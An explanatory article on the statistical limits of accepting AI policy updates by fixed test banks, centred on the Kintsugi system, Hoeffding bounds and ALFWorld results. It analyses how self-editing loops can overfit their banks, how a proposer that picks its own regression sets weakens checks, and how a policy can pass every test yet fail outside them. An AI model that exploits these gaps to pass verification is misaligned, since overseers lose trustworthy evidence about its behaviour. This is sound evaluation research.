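# Accepting policy updates by test bank: what finite-bank guarantees certify and what they do not

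## Policies, test banks and acceptance rules

A policy is the rule, program or model by which a system chooses its actions or outputs. Thermostats, chess programs and language models all have one. Many AI systems change policy repeatedly after their first release, and in some, the system itself or another model working alongside it proposes the changes. Any change could make the system worse, so a common safeguard is to score the old and new policies on a list of test cases fixed in advance, and to adopt the new policy only if its score is no lower. Programmers run regression tests on ordinary software for the same reason.

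The rule is easy to state, takes little effort to apply, and provides a guarantee. How far that guarantee extends depends on how the test cases relate to the situations the system will meet in use. Working this out requires some vocabulary and one piece of statistics.

### A household robot and its 20 chores

Suppose a robot does chores in a kitchen, and a program of if-then rules determines its next action. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a policy, in its most general form, as a probability distribution over actions given everything the agent has observed so far. The robot's program is a simple case that maps the present state of the kitchen and the current chore to one action.

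The program now in use is the incumbent. The robot keeps trying to pour from a capped bottle, so an engineer or an automatic editor adds a rule to remove the cap first. That edit is an update, and the edited program is the candidate.

To choose between the two, the owner keeps a bank, a finite and declared set of test cases. Here it holds 20 chores, each with a fixed starting arrangement of the kitchen. A verifier is the procedure that runs a policy on the bank and scores the result, with 1 for a finished chore, 0 for a failure and perhaps something in between for partial completion. Write $m(x,K)$ for the score of policy $K$ on case $x$. The bank score is the mean over the bank $B$:

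$$M_B(K) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} m(x,K).$$

The acceptance rule is the fixed test that decides whether the candidate $K'$ replaces the incumbent $K$. The simplest rule accepts $K'$ exactly when $M_B(K') \geq M_B(K)$. If $K$ finishes 15 of the 20 chores and $K'$ finishes 16, then $M_B(K) = 0.75$ and $M_B(K') = 0.80$, so $K'$ becomes the new incumbent.

If the bank stays the same and the verifier always returns the same score for the same policy, the bank score never falls below its starting value, no matter how many updates are made. This requires no statistics, because each accepted candidate scores at least as high as the incumbent it replaces, and a rejected candidate leaves the incumbent in place. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls proved statements of this sort "finite-bank guarantees". They cover only scores on the declared bank.

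Even on the bank itself, the mean can rise while the candidate gets worse at a particular chore. The candidate may have reached 16 by finishing two new chores and failing one that the incumbent could do and the household relied on (perhaps it now stalls at an open jug because it is looking for a cap). An evaluator who cares about particular chores can forbid a loss on any single case, or can use a focused bank of cases the update should improve and a protected bank of cases it must not make worse. The rule then requires a gain on the focused bank and no fall on the protected one. This makes such losses less likely to be accepted, but if the rule uses the mean over the protected bank, a gain on one protected chore can still offset a loss on another.

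Chance also affects scores. If the robot's grip sometimes slips, two runs of the same policy on the same 20 chores can give different scores, and a candidate can pass on a lucky run. Averaging several runs per chore reduces the problem.

### The policy helps to choose its own states

A robot doing a chore takes many actions, perhaps 50, and each one changes the kitchen in which it takes the next. A policy's state distribution is how often the system is in each possible state while that policy is running. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ when policy $\pi$ has chosen all the earlier actions, and $d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t$ for the average over a run of $T$ steps. The subscript $\pi$ shows that the distribution depends on the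 policy. For example, a robot that leaves drawers open will spend much of its time in states that a tidier robot never reaches.

They studied imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's choices. If the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states that the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can grow as large as $T^2\epsilon$, because a first mistake can carry it into states the expert never demonstrated, where it errs again. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, that is 25 mistakes, compared with $T\epsilon = 0.5$ if one mistake did not lead to others. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point out that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$. The extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$ if the learner's error rate is $\epsilon$ on the states it visits itself and the expert could recover from the learner's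 mistakes within a few steps.

The choice of what counts as a case in a test bank affects which states the candidate is scored on. If a case is a starting arrangement, and the verifier runs the candidate from there to the end of the chore, the score depends on the states the candidate itself reaches. If the bank instead holds snapshots from the incumbent's runs, and the verifier checks one decision per snapshot, the score covers only states the incumbent reached. The candidate could do well in those states and badly in the ones its own actions lead to.

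### Three claims about a passed test

The candidate has won by 16 chores to 15. The owner might now make any of three claims.

The weakest claim about a policy update is that the score did not fall on this bank. To support it, it is enough to run the old and updated policies on the bank, compare their scores, and keep a record so that someone else can repeat the run.

A stronger claim is that expected performance did not fall on the distribution the bank came from. The owner hardly cares about these 20 chores as such, and wants to know about the whole range of chores the robot will get. Call that range, with the frequency of each chore in it, the distribution $D$. Population performance is the expected score over it,

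$$\mu(K) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[m(x,K)].$$

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) defines the mean performance of a robot policy in this way, over a distribution that can cover tasks, objects, lighting, table texture and the positions of objects and robot. Nobody can observe $\mu(K)$ directly. The bank score estimates it, and a claim about $\mu(K)$ needs an argument about how the cases got into the bank.

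The same distinction applies to evaluating language models. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions a benchmark contains, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. According to NIST's announcement of the report, *New Report*, the uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the choice of questions, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

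Suppose the cap rule makes the robot start finishing 5% of all chores and stop finishing another 10%. The candidate's population performance is then five percentage points lower. Yet on a bank of 20 chores picked at random, the gains will equal or outnumber the losses about 39% of the time, and the plain rule will then adopt the candidate. This is a false acceptance, meaning the adoption of a candidate that fails the stated requirement, which here is that population performance be no lower. With 134 chores in the bank, the figure drops to roughly 8%. The finite-bank guarantee still holds in all these cases, because the score on the bank did not fall.

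The strongest claim is that performance will not fall in other conditions, such as a different house, a new model of refrigerator or a family with other habits. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution the bank represents and the one the system encounters in use. Adding more cases from the old distribution does not support a claim about performance under such a shift. Support has to come from experiments in the new conditions or from further assumptions, such as that the new kitchens differ from the old only in features the program does not use.

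The update itself may even cause the shift. Seldin's (2025) textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a program that predicts congestion on a network link. If operators use the predictions to reroute traffic, the traffic changes and the predictions are no longer valid. Likewise, a household that sees its robot open bottles will start to hand it more bottles.

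### Independent sampling and Hoeffding's bound

A bank score can support a claim about population performance if the evaluator draws the cases independently from $D$. The cases are then independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each draw follows the same distribution and its outcome gives no information about the others.

If an evaluator picks one chore at random and enters it 20 times, the bank of 20 cases provides only as much information as a single case, and the mean score is 0 or 1 however many copies the bank holds. Twenty chores from a single kitchen with a sticking refrigerator door have a milder form of the same problem if the claim is about kitchens in general. Hand-picked cases have a different problem because they may not represent any distribution that anyone could name.

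The policy also has to be independent of the cases. If the engineer wrote the cap rule after watching the robot fail on these chores, the candidate is partly fitted to the bank, and its score there will tend to overstate its population performance. Testing the candidate on fresh cases avoids this bias. Held-out cases are those that were not used to propose or accept updates.

Given independent cases, how far can the bank score lie above the population performance? Wassily Hoeffding answered this in 1963 for scores within a known range. For $n$ independent scores in $[0,1]$ with common expectation $\mu$ and mean $\hat\mu$,

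$$\Pr[\hat\mu - \mu \geq \varepsilon] \leq e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Seldin gives the full proof, which is sketched here. For any $\lambda > 0$, Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds a level $c$ with probability at most its expectation divided by $c$) bounds the probability by $e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}$ times the expectation of $e^{\lambda\sum_i (X_i-\mu)}$, where the $X_i$ are the individual scores. Because the scores are independent, that expectation splits into a product of $n$ factors. Without independence, the argument would stop at this step. A lemma of Hoeffding's shows that each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ for a score in $[0,1]$. The bound is therefore $e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon + n\lambda^2/8}$, which is smallest at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

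In practice one fixes the tolerated error probability $\alpha$ first. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = \alpha$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a one-sided confidence bound. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$\mu(K) \;\geq\; M_B(K) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

The square root is the radius of the bound. The bound is one-sided, covering only the case where a policy is worse than its score, because that is the error that matters when deciding whether to adopt the policy.

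For $\alpha = 0.05$ and a bank of $n = 134$ household games, the number Cao and colleagues use, the radius is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)} = \sqrt{\ln 20/268} \approx 0.106$. A policy that scored 0.90 on 134 independent cases would therefore have a lower bound of about 0.79 on its population performance. For the robot's 20 chores the radius is 0.274, so the candidate's score of 0.80 gives a lower bound of about 0.53. The radius is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it to 0.05 takes about 600 cases, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 15,000.

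The 95% is a probability over random draws of the bank. The population performance is a fixed number, and the bound computed from any one bank is either below it or not. If many evaluators each drew a bank and computed a bound for the same policy, at most 5% of them in the long run would get a bound above the population performance.

Hoeffding's bound requires only that the scores are independent and lie in a known range, but this generality can make it loose. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the bound to trial runs of policies and notes that it can be conservative when outcomes cluster away from the ends of the range. The paper also gives the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the sample variance and can be much tighter for a reliable policy. When each outcome is simply a success or a failure, the bound can be calculated exactly.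 After 134 successes in 134 cases, Hoeffding's lower bound on the success rate is 0.894 at 95% confidence. A policy with true success rate $p$ succeeds in all 134 cases with probability $p^{134}$, which falls below 0.05 once $p$ is below about 0.978, so 0.978 is also a valid lower bound at that confidence.

An acceptance rule compares two policies, which takes more cases than measuring one to the same precision. On each case, the candidate's score minus the incumbent's lies between $-1$ and $1$. This range is twice as wide as that of a single score, so the radius doubles, to 0.211 for 134 cases and 0.547 for 20. Hoeffding's bound would show that the cap rule did no harm on average only if the candidate finished at least 11 more of the 20 chores than the incumbent. The incumbent already finishes 15, so no result on this bank could show it. A sign test, which counts only the chores on which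 the two policies differ, requires less evidence. Five gains and no losses would be enough, since the probability of five heads in a row from a fair coin is 1 in 32. The actual result, 16 chores against 15, falls well short of both requirements. Real robot evaluations are often not much larger than this one. Badithela and colleagues report that most studies use roughly 20 to 40 trials.

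## Kintsugi: a proof about declared banks, and the experiments beside it

Kintsugi, which Cao and colleagues introduced in May 2026, keeps its policy in a knowledge base, a human-readable file of facts, conditions, rules and goals. A program called the executor reads this file and chooses every action without calling a language model. A language model is used only between runs, to analyze failures and propose changes to the file. A verifier scores the knowledge base with each proposed change applied, and a fixed rule decides whether to keep the change.

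The clearest results come from ALFWorld, a collection of household text games that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built on a simulator with 120 rooms. To complete a task such as putting a clean knife in the drawer, the player reads a description of the surroundings and types commands to go somewhere, open something or pick something up.

### From a failed game to a new rule

The knowledge base has eight layers that the language model can edit. The lower ones turn the game's text into facts and name useful conditions, such as "the target object is in hand". Others record what objects are good for (a microwave heats, a cabinet opens), what each action does, and which action to take when. The rest hold recovery rules, a log of earlier edits, and the sequence of steps for each kind of task. The executor checks the action rules in order of priority and fires the first whose condition is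 true.

In one early failure, the agent carried the right object to the right cabinet, but the cabinet was shut. The repair was a rule called OpenGoalRecep. It opens a closed, openable goal receptacle if the agent is standing there with the target in hand and the task ends with a deposit. Cao and colleagues mention a broader rule that always opens containers. That rule would help with shut cabinets, but elsewhere it would waste steps or issue invalid commands. A new rule can also change behavior in games its author didn't consider, because it may fire before an older rule does.

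The editing model can only read failure traces and the interface code, write to the knowledge base and a notes file, and run one fixed verifier command. Each proposal must be a typed edit that names the layer, the entry, the operation and the new content. A deterministic program, the applier, rejects any edit that has malformed content or refers to a condition or skill that does not exist. A few trial games then check each remaining edit for crashes before the verifier runs the banks that decide acceptance.

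### The acceptance rule and what follows from it

Let $K_t$ be the incumbent at step $t$ and $K'$ the candidate that the applier returns, with $K' = \bot$ if the applier rejects the edit. The verifier uses a focused bank $T_t$ and a protected bank $P_t$. As before, $M_B(K)$ is the mean success of $K$ on bank $B$. The gate accepts $K'$ exactly when all of the following hold:

$$K' \neq \bot, \qquad M_{P_t}(K') \geq M_{P_t}(K_t),$$

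$$\text{and either } M_{T_t}(K') > M_{T_t}(K_t) \ \text{ or } \ \big(M_{T_t}(K') = M_{T_t}(K_t) \text{ and } H_{T_t}(K') > H_{T_t}(K_t)\big).$$

For OpenGoalRecep, the focused bank covered deposits into closed containers. The protected bank covered deposits into open containers and into receptacles that do not open, which the incumbent could already handle.

The last condition uses $H$, a measure of "trajectory health". It scores how well a run went even if it didn't succeed, for example by the rate of invalid actions or the distance left to the goal, with the sign set so that higher is better. This allows the test to accept edits that are necessary but not yet sufficient for success. For example, a heating task needs rules for finding the potato, reaching the microwave and using it, but the first rule alone doesn't complete any games. The evaluator has to declare the health measure before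 the test. Without one, only a gain in success satisfies the condition.

Cao and colleagues prove three propositions about this procedure. Proposition 1 states that if $K_t$ is well typed and the applier returns a candidate, the candidate is well typed too. In other words, every entry fits the format of its layer, and every condition or skill that an entry refers to exists. The applier has checked the entries that the edit touched, and the others were in order beforehand. (This step needs some care if an edit can delete or rename a condition, because rules that the edit did not touch may still refer to it. The operations that Cao and colleagues list mostly add or modify.)

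Proposition 2 is the finite-bank guarantee. After an accepted edit,

$$M_{P_t}(K_{t+1}) \geq M_{P_t}(K_t),$$

and on the focused bank either success has risen or it has stayed level while health has risen. The proof takes one line. An accepted candidate becomes $K_{t+1}$, and the gate accepts a candidate only if these inequalities hold. The proposition therefore restates the acceptance rule with $K_{t+1}$ in place of $K'$, and the proof in the paper makes no secret of this.

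A rejected edit leaves the policy unchanged, $K_{t+1} = K_t$ (Proposition 3). This also follows from the definition of the procedure, but it matters in practice because the editing model can propose any number of bad changes, and those that fail the checks are logged but not applied.

All three propositions hold even if the editing model never proposes a useful edit. A gate that rejected every edit would satisfy them.

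### Deterministic scores and other assumptions

The proofs treat $M_B(K)$ as a fixed number, so scoring the same knowledge base twice on the same bank must give the same result. Kintsugi comes closer to this than most language-model agents, because its executor follows fixed rules and samples no text.

For other agents the assumption can fail badly. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent with a package of written memory that an outer loop keeps revising. Among tasks that the starting package had solved at every attempt, running an identical package again "broke" 25.9%, while accepted updates broke 9.5%, or 4 tasks out of 42. Scores from two runs of an unchanged package on 10 to 14 tasks could differ by about 12 percentage points. A rule that forbids any fall in the score could therefore reject an exact copy of the current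 agent. A later section covers statistical tests that evaluators can use for such noisy scores.

The proposition's guarantee is less secure for Kintsugi's robot experiments than for its text games. Shridhar and colleagues note that physics-based environments can behave non-deterministically. When they do, the guarantee holds only for the scores from one particular run.

The proof also assumes that the success signal is correct. If a game reports a false win, $M$ still counts it. The verifier must also score the same file that the executor will later use. Cao and colleagues therefore have their ALFWorld verifier reload the program's modules before each check, since otherwise it could score an old copy of the knowledge base still in memory.

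### How an average hides a lost task

Even with deterministic scores, Proposition 2 protects only the mean score across the protected tasks, so gains on some tasks can offset losses on others, as with the robot's chores.

A case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong is a "negative flip" in the terminology of *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), and the negative flip rate is the number of such cases divided by the size of the bank. If a candidate gains $w$ tasks and loses $\ell$ on a bank of $N$, then

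$$M(K') - M(K) = \frac{w - \ell}{N}.$$

The protected check requires $w \geq \ell$ but does not otherwise limit $\ell$. If the incumbent solves $s$ of the $N$ tasks, a candidate can gain at most $N - s$, so one that passes can lose at most $\min(s, N-s)$. This allows up to 48 losses when the incumbent solves 52 of 100 tasks, and none when it solves all 100.

When scores are pass or fail and do not vary between runs, protecting only tasks that the incumbent solves avoids this problem, because the check on the mean becomes a check on every task. Kintsugi's main ALFWorld run followed this pattern, since each family of tasks was at 100% before it was protected. The rule does not require this, and Cao and colleagues also describe protected checks on "a broader fresh-seed window", where the incumbent may fail some cases.

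Swaps are common under a gate that uses only an average score. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that revise a written skill document and keep any edit that raises the mean validation score. Using four language models and five benchmarks, they measured the share of items solved by the incumbent that were lost after an accepted edit. Across models, this share ranged from 2.5% to 9.6% on ALFWorld and from 38.7% to 45.6% on OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions about business documents. Some of these losses are probably noise, because an unchanged agent can also lose tasks on a second run, and Wang and colleagues accept that random variation can remain in their comparison. Their baseline gate also has no separate protected bank. The figures show that an average can hide large losses, but they do not provide an estimate of the losses in Kintsugi.

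Cao and colleagues encountered a swap in their robot experiments. In a task of fitting several nuts onto pegs, a rule to begin with the square nut solved one starting arrangement but broke another. They adopted a rule that chooses the order based on the scene.

The direct remedy is to require $m(x,K') \geq m(x,K_t)$ for every task $x$ in the protected bank. But a candidate that gains 20 protected tasks and loses one is then rejected until that loss is repaired, and if the two goals really conflict, the system may never accept another update. With noisy scores, a single unlucky run can block a good edit. *ESCROW* (2026), which concerns agents for company workflows, instead requires a candidate to reach at least $(1-\epsilon)$ times the original baseline's pass rate in every category of task, for a small tolerance $\epsilon$. Gains in one category then cannot offset large losses in another,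 though gains on some tasks can still offset losses on others in the same category.

### Two accepted updates that lead nowhere

The subscript $t$ on $P_t$ and $T_t$ allows the banks to differ from one update to the next. Proposition 2 can therefore compare $K_1$ with $K_0$ on one protected bank and $K_2$ with $K_1$ on another, in which case it does not establish how $K_2$ compares with $K_0$.

Accepted updates can form a cycle if the banks change between steps, as an example with two tasks shows. Policy $K$ solves only task $a$, and policy $K'$ solves only task $b$. At the first step, $K$ is the incumbent, $K'$ is the candidate, and both banks consist of task $b$. The score rises from 0 to 1 on each bank, so the gate accepts $K'$. At the second step, $K$ is the candidate and both banks consist of task $a$. The score again rises from 0 to 1 on each bank, so the gate accepts $K$. Both updates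 satisfy Proposition 2, but the system is back where it started, and it could repeat this cycle forever while recording an improvement at every step.

The loop does not depend on the unreasonable choice to protect only a task that the incumbent fails. Suppose both policies also solve a third task $c$, and the protected bank is $\{c\}$ at both steps. The score on $c$ stays at 1, but the system still loses $a$, then regains $a$ and loses $b$.

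Keeping one protected bank $P$ for all updates restores the chain,

$$M_P(K_0) \leq M_P(K_1) \leq M_P(K_2) \leq \dots,$$

so the protected mean at any later time is at least what it was at the start. This does not by itself break the loop. If the fixed bank is $\{a,b\}$, both policies have a mean of one half, and each can replace the other as long as the focused bank changes. Checking each task stops the loop at the first step, where $a$ would go from solved to unsolved.

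| Protected bank | Check | $K \to K'$, focused bank $\{b\}$ | $K' \to K$, focused bank $\{a\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{b\}$, then $\{a\}$ | Mean | 0 to 1, accept | 0 to 1, accept |
| $\{a,b\}$ both times | Mean | ½ to ½, accept | ½ to ½, accept |
| $\{a,b\}$ both times | Every task | $a$ falls, reject | Does not arise |

A fixed focused bank with a fixed health measure would also prevent loops, because every accepted edit would have to raise success, or raise health at equal success, on the same cases. But an engineer who wants to repair cabinets this week and lamps the next needs the focus to move. A protected bank that only grows is more practical. Each newly solved task joins the bank, and a check on every task keeps it solved. Checking only the mean is not enough here either, because gains on recent additions could offset losses on the original tasks.

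In 2004, de Jong's *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* described this problem in coevolution, a branch of evolutionary computing in which candidate solutions evolve alongside the tests that score them. In his example, a learner solves test $A$ but not test $B$, and the algorithm then discards $A$ as uninformative. A new learner that solves $B$ but not $A$ looks strictly better on the remaining tests, so it replaces the first, and the ability to solve $A$ is lost. De Jong sketches a proof that no fixed number of backup layers of learners and tests is enough to prevent this. Keeping every learner and test does prevent it, but requires resources that grow without limit. His own algorithm discards some learners and tests and still guarantees progress, but it maintains an archive of learners. It guarantees that some learner in the archive can still solve each set of tests, whereas Kintsugi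 has one policy in use at a time.

The choice of bank also matters if the proposer can influence it. In Cao and colleagues' notation, a proposed edit includes its content, metric and regression set, and the edit's expected effect determines the focused bank. The propositions hold for any banks, including ones that suit the edit. In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in agents that revise a library of written skills. Their system turns a skill's past runs into tests, accepts an edit only if it passes all of them, and sends most failures back for repair. Of the versions that passed, 9% made the agent worse on held-out old tasks when the tests stayed frozen during repair, compared with 24% when fresh tests took account of the candidate under repair.

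Yi and colleagues also compared keeping tests from one version of a skill to the next with writing new tests for each version. With the same budget for running tests, keeping tests reduced the loss of accuracy on old tasks by 1.6 percentage points.

Even so, a frozen set of tests did worst among the maintenance schemes they tried. Performance on old tasks fell by 10.6 points with the frozen set, 8.5 points with a set that only grew, and 7.3 points with one that the system rewrote every 50 rounds. This is probably because the frozen tests covered fewer of the old tasks: 71% by their measure, compared with 81% for the growing set and 86% for the rewritten set. But rewriting has the weakness shown in the two-task example. By the end, 22% of the groups of behavior that the tests protected at the start had no protection. Carrying the most critical tests over from one rewrite to the next reduced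 that to 9%. An evaluator who wants both chaining and coverage can keep a permanent core of protected tasks and renew the rest.

### ALFWorld: 0, 41, 59, 134

The propositions leave open whether the editing loop ever finds anything worth accepting. For that, Cao and colleagues turn to experiments.

The main ALFWorld run used a strong editing model, GPT-5.5, and began with a bare scaffold that had no task rules and solved none of the 134 games, each limited to 50 steps. Eight rules for finding, carrying and depositing objects brought the total to 41. Two more, for examining an object under a lamp, raised it to 59, and a final three, for cleaning, heating and cooling, raised it to 134. In each round, the target family went from no games solved to all of them, and the families already solved stayed fully solved.

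This is good evidence that the edits were local. The lamp rules did not interfere with the rules for carrying objects, although the executor reads them all from one list. It is also evidence that the knowledge is in the file. The language model GPT-4o won 47 of the same 134 games without the knowledge base, 68 with the file pasted into its prompt, and 132 with tools for looking up entries. The executor, running the file directly, won all 134.

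A perfect score on ALFWorld is less remarkable than it sounds, however. Shridhar and colleagues call designing rule-based experts for these games "relatively straightforward", and they used one to train their own agent. The six task types follow fixed recipes, so a short list of rules can solve them all. Kintsugi's contribution is that a language model found such a list by reading failure traces and making small typed edits, with a gate checking each round.

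The gate rejected nothing in the one ALFWorld run for which Cao and colleagues give a complete numerical audit. The weaker GPT-4o did the editing in that run and made 10 proposals, all of which passed the applier and the verifier and went into the knowledge base. The first nine left success at 0 of 134 games. They filled in missing descriptions of tasks and policies, which counted as progress on the interface. After the tenth edit, success rose to all 134.

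The protected check had no effect in this run. While the incumbent solves no games, its mean is zero on any bank, and no candidate can score lower. Nine of the ten acceptances therefore depended on the health branch alone, and the tenth went from solving no games to solving all of them. The audit shows that a weaker model can build a working policy through the typed interface, at least when the interface specifies the kinds of task and policy it expects. Without this help, GPT-4o kept proposing malformed or overly narrow rules, and the run did not converge. The audit provides no evidence about how well the gate catches harmful edits, because the gate caught none.

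The robot experiments, where the gate rejected many proposals, provide better evidence for that. In one task the robot has to insert a frame into a stand and hang a tool on it. Some edits brought the tip of the frame closer to the base without completing the task, and the verifier rejected them. They look much like edits that the health branch could accept, since success stayed level and an intermediate measure improved. Cao and colleagues required actual success there but accepted interface progress in the ALFWorld audit. The evaluator's choice of health measure, made before the test, therefore has a large effect on which edits are accepted.

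One experiment with a frozen knowledge base shows that a policy can lose a part without lowering its success score. Cao and colleagues disabled recovery from invalid commands and ran 120 ALFWorld episodes. The system still solved all 120, but a separate probe that deliberately issued an invalid command went from passing to failing. A protected bank made up of those 120 episodes would have accepted an edit that removed the recovery rule.

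### Results on other benchmarks

Cao and colleagues report five other sets of results, which differ considerably in how the scored cases relate to the cases behind the edits.

| Benchmark | What the system does | Result | Scored cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Crafts items from recipes | 100/100 | A fixed list of 100 items |
| WebShop | Finds and buys a requested product | 52% | 100 fixed sessions |
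| MetaWorld, 10 tasks | Moves objects with a simulated arm | 496/500 | New reset seeds, same task families |
| MetaWorld, 50 tasks | As above | 2,458/2,500 | New reset seeds, same task families |
| Predicators | Plans symbolic manipulation tasks | 1,997/2,000 | 10 seeds in each of four task families |
| RoboSuite | Performs 15 single-arm tasks | 68/75 | Five reset seeds per task |

WebShop is the least natural fit because its product pages do not always show the attribute that decides whether an item matches the request, and its search results can rank the right item below near misses. A local rule may therefore repair one group of sessions and fail on another. A check on the mean also leaves the most room for swaps on WebShop, since the accepted knowledge base solves only about half the sessions.

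In MetaWorld, a reset seed sets the objects' starting positions for an attempt. Across the 50 tasks, the system succeeded in 2,466 of 2,500 attempts with the training seeds and in 2,458 with new ones. This small drop suggests that the rules were not fitted to particular starting positions. The test still covers only familiar tasks, because Cao and colleagues did not use MetaWorld's separate protocol that holds out whole families of tasks. Success was also lower on some tasks, for instance 40 out of 50 attempts on one that involves sweeping an object into a hole.

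In RoboSuite, the system succeeded at least four times out of five on 14 of the tasks but never on the tool-hanging task. Cao and colleagues attribute that failure to the lack of a reliable low-level skill for inserting the frame, which no edit to the high-level rules could supply. They describe RoboSuite as evidence about the limits of the approach. In all these robot experiments, the system read object positions from the simulator or a similar ready-made source, so none tests whether it could recognize objects through a camera.

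### Why 134 out of 134 does not mean 97.8%

ALFWorld has 3,553 training games, 140 "seen" games in familiar rooms, and 134 "unseen" games in rooms absent from training. Shridhar and colleagues designed the unseen games to measure how well an agent copes with new surroundings. If a policy had been finished before anyone drew 134 random games to test it, a perfect score would support the previous section's 95% lower bound of about 97.8% on its true success rate. That bound is based on the probability $p^{134}$ that a policy with true success rate $p$ wins every game.

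Kintsugi's 134 games were not fresh in this sense, and none were left over for a separate test. The audited run used the full set for every verifier call, and its 1,474 episodes are exactly 11 passes through the 134 games. In the main run, the three repaired families had 41, 18 and 75 games, which total 134. The 41 are 24 games of moving one object and 17 of moving two, and the 75 are 31 of cleaning, 23 of heating and 21 of cooling.

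The formula $p^{134}$ assumes that the policy does not depend on the games. An editing loop violates this assumption because the editor reads traces of failed games and the loop can continue until no failures remain. In the extreme case, the editor could write one rule per game, such as sending the agent straight to the third drawer in game 1. The resulting policy would win all 134 games but might win almost none elsewhere. A policy fixed in advance with a true success rate of 80% has about a one in ten trillion chance of a perfect score. If the loop instead keeps editing the policy until it wins every game, a perfect score is certain whatever the true success rate, so the score places no lower bound on that rate.

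Kintsugi is far from that extreme. Thirteen general rules about carrying, opening and heating things cannot store the answers to 134 separate games, and it would be surprising if they worked in these rooms and almost nowhere else. But this is a judgment about what the rules contain, and it does not restore the 97.8% figure.

The loop could easily have used the training games for all its acceptance decisions and saved the 134 for a single, separate final test. Even then the claim would have needed some care, because the simulator has only 120 rooms. Some of the 134 games must share a room, so they are not independent samples of homes.

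MetaWorld comes closer to supporting a figure of this kind. If the new reset seeds act as independent draws and were not used to accept edits, Hoeffding's bound applies to the 2,500 attempts, even though the 50 tasks differ in difficulty. The radius is $\sqrt{\ln 20/5000} \approx 0.024$, which gives a 95% lower bound of about 95.9% on mean success. This bound covers new starting positions in those 50 tasks, but not other tasks.

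Cao and colleagues ask readers to take their perfect scores on ALFWorld and TextCraft as "closure on their declared evaluation banks, not as open-ended generalization". They support the scores with repeated runs of the frozen knowledge base, a breakdown by task type, and experiments in which they removed parts of the knowledge base. This is good evidence that the scores are real and that the knowledge base produces them, but repeating the same games gives little evidence about other games. They also say that their proofs do not show that Kintsugi will solve a benchmark, and do not certify its behavior outside the states, perception and skills that the banks cover.

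## Why a bank result does not reach untested states, and what can extend it

The limit that Cao and colleagues place on their proofs applies to any gate that sees only bank scores, as a simple construction shows.

### Two policies with the same test record

Take a candidate $K'$ for the kitchen robot that chooses each action from the current state without any randomness, and suppose it passes its bank. Let $V$ be the set of states in which it acted during the test. With 20 chores of 50 steps each, $V$ has at most 1,000 members. Now define another policy,

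$$\tilde K(s) = \begin{cases} K'(s) & \text{if } s \in V,\\ \text{stop} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where stopping ends the chore as a failure.

Run $\tilde K$ on the same bank. Each chore begins in a state in $V$, so both policies choose the same first action. The kitchen responds in the same way, so the next state is the same too, and it is again in $V$. Repeating this argument to the end of the chore shows that the two runs match in every state, action and score. A gate that sees only these results must accept both policies or reject both. (If the policy has memory, $s$ has to stand for the whole history of the run. If chance affects the kitchen, the verifier has to replay the same chance events for both policies.)

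The policies can differ completely outside the bank. If no later chore starts in a state from $V$, then $\tilde K$ never finishes another chore, while $K'$ may finish most of them. In that case $\tilde K$ has a bank score of 0.80 but a population performance of 0. So even a perfect score on a finite bank guarantees nothing about untested states unless the evaluator adds an assumption.

The construction proves that every candidate has a bad twin, but not that real updates produce one or often come close. $\tilde K$ needs a list of every state the test visited, and an engineer who adds a rule about bottle caps does not write such a list. In a readable file like Kintsugi's, the list would be easy to spot. An evaluator who reads the policy has more information than the scores provide, and the construction is not an argument against a gate that uses that information. A large neural network is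 harder to read and has room for such a list, but that is not evidence that it contains one.

### Random cases and the failures they miss

$\tilde K$ depends on the bank because its definition uses the states the test visited. Random sampling helps if the cases are drawn after the policy is fixed instead of before.

Suppose the candidate fails on every bottle with a childproof cap, and such bottles come up in 1% of chores. A bank of $n$ independent chores contains no such bottle with probability $0.99^n$. For 134 chores, this probability is about 26%. The evaluator needs 299 chores to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

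| Share of chores on which the candidate fails | Chance that 134 random chores include none of them | Chores needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 87% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. For any given bank, some policy passes it and fails everywhere else. But for any given policy with a sizable failure rate, most large random banks will include a state where it fails. These statements are compatible because the policy can depend on the bank only in the first.

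Even when the bank includes a childproof cap, a gate that checks only the mean may accept the candidate. The score may also understate the harm, since an unfinished chore and a flooded kitchen both score 0. An evaluator who worries about a particular rare failure should deliberately put it in the protected bank.

### How much a small shift can cost

To carry a claim about $D$, the distribution that supplied the cases, over to another distribution $D'$, the evaluator can assume that the two are close. A common measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of cases:

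$$\mathrm{TV}(D,D') = \sup_A |D(A) - D'(A)|.$$

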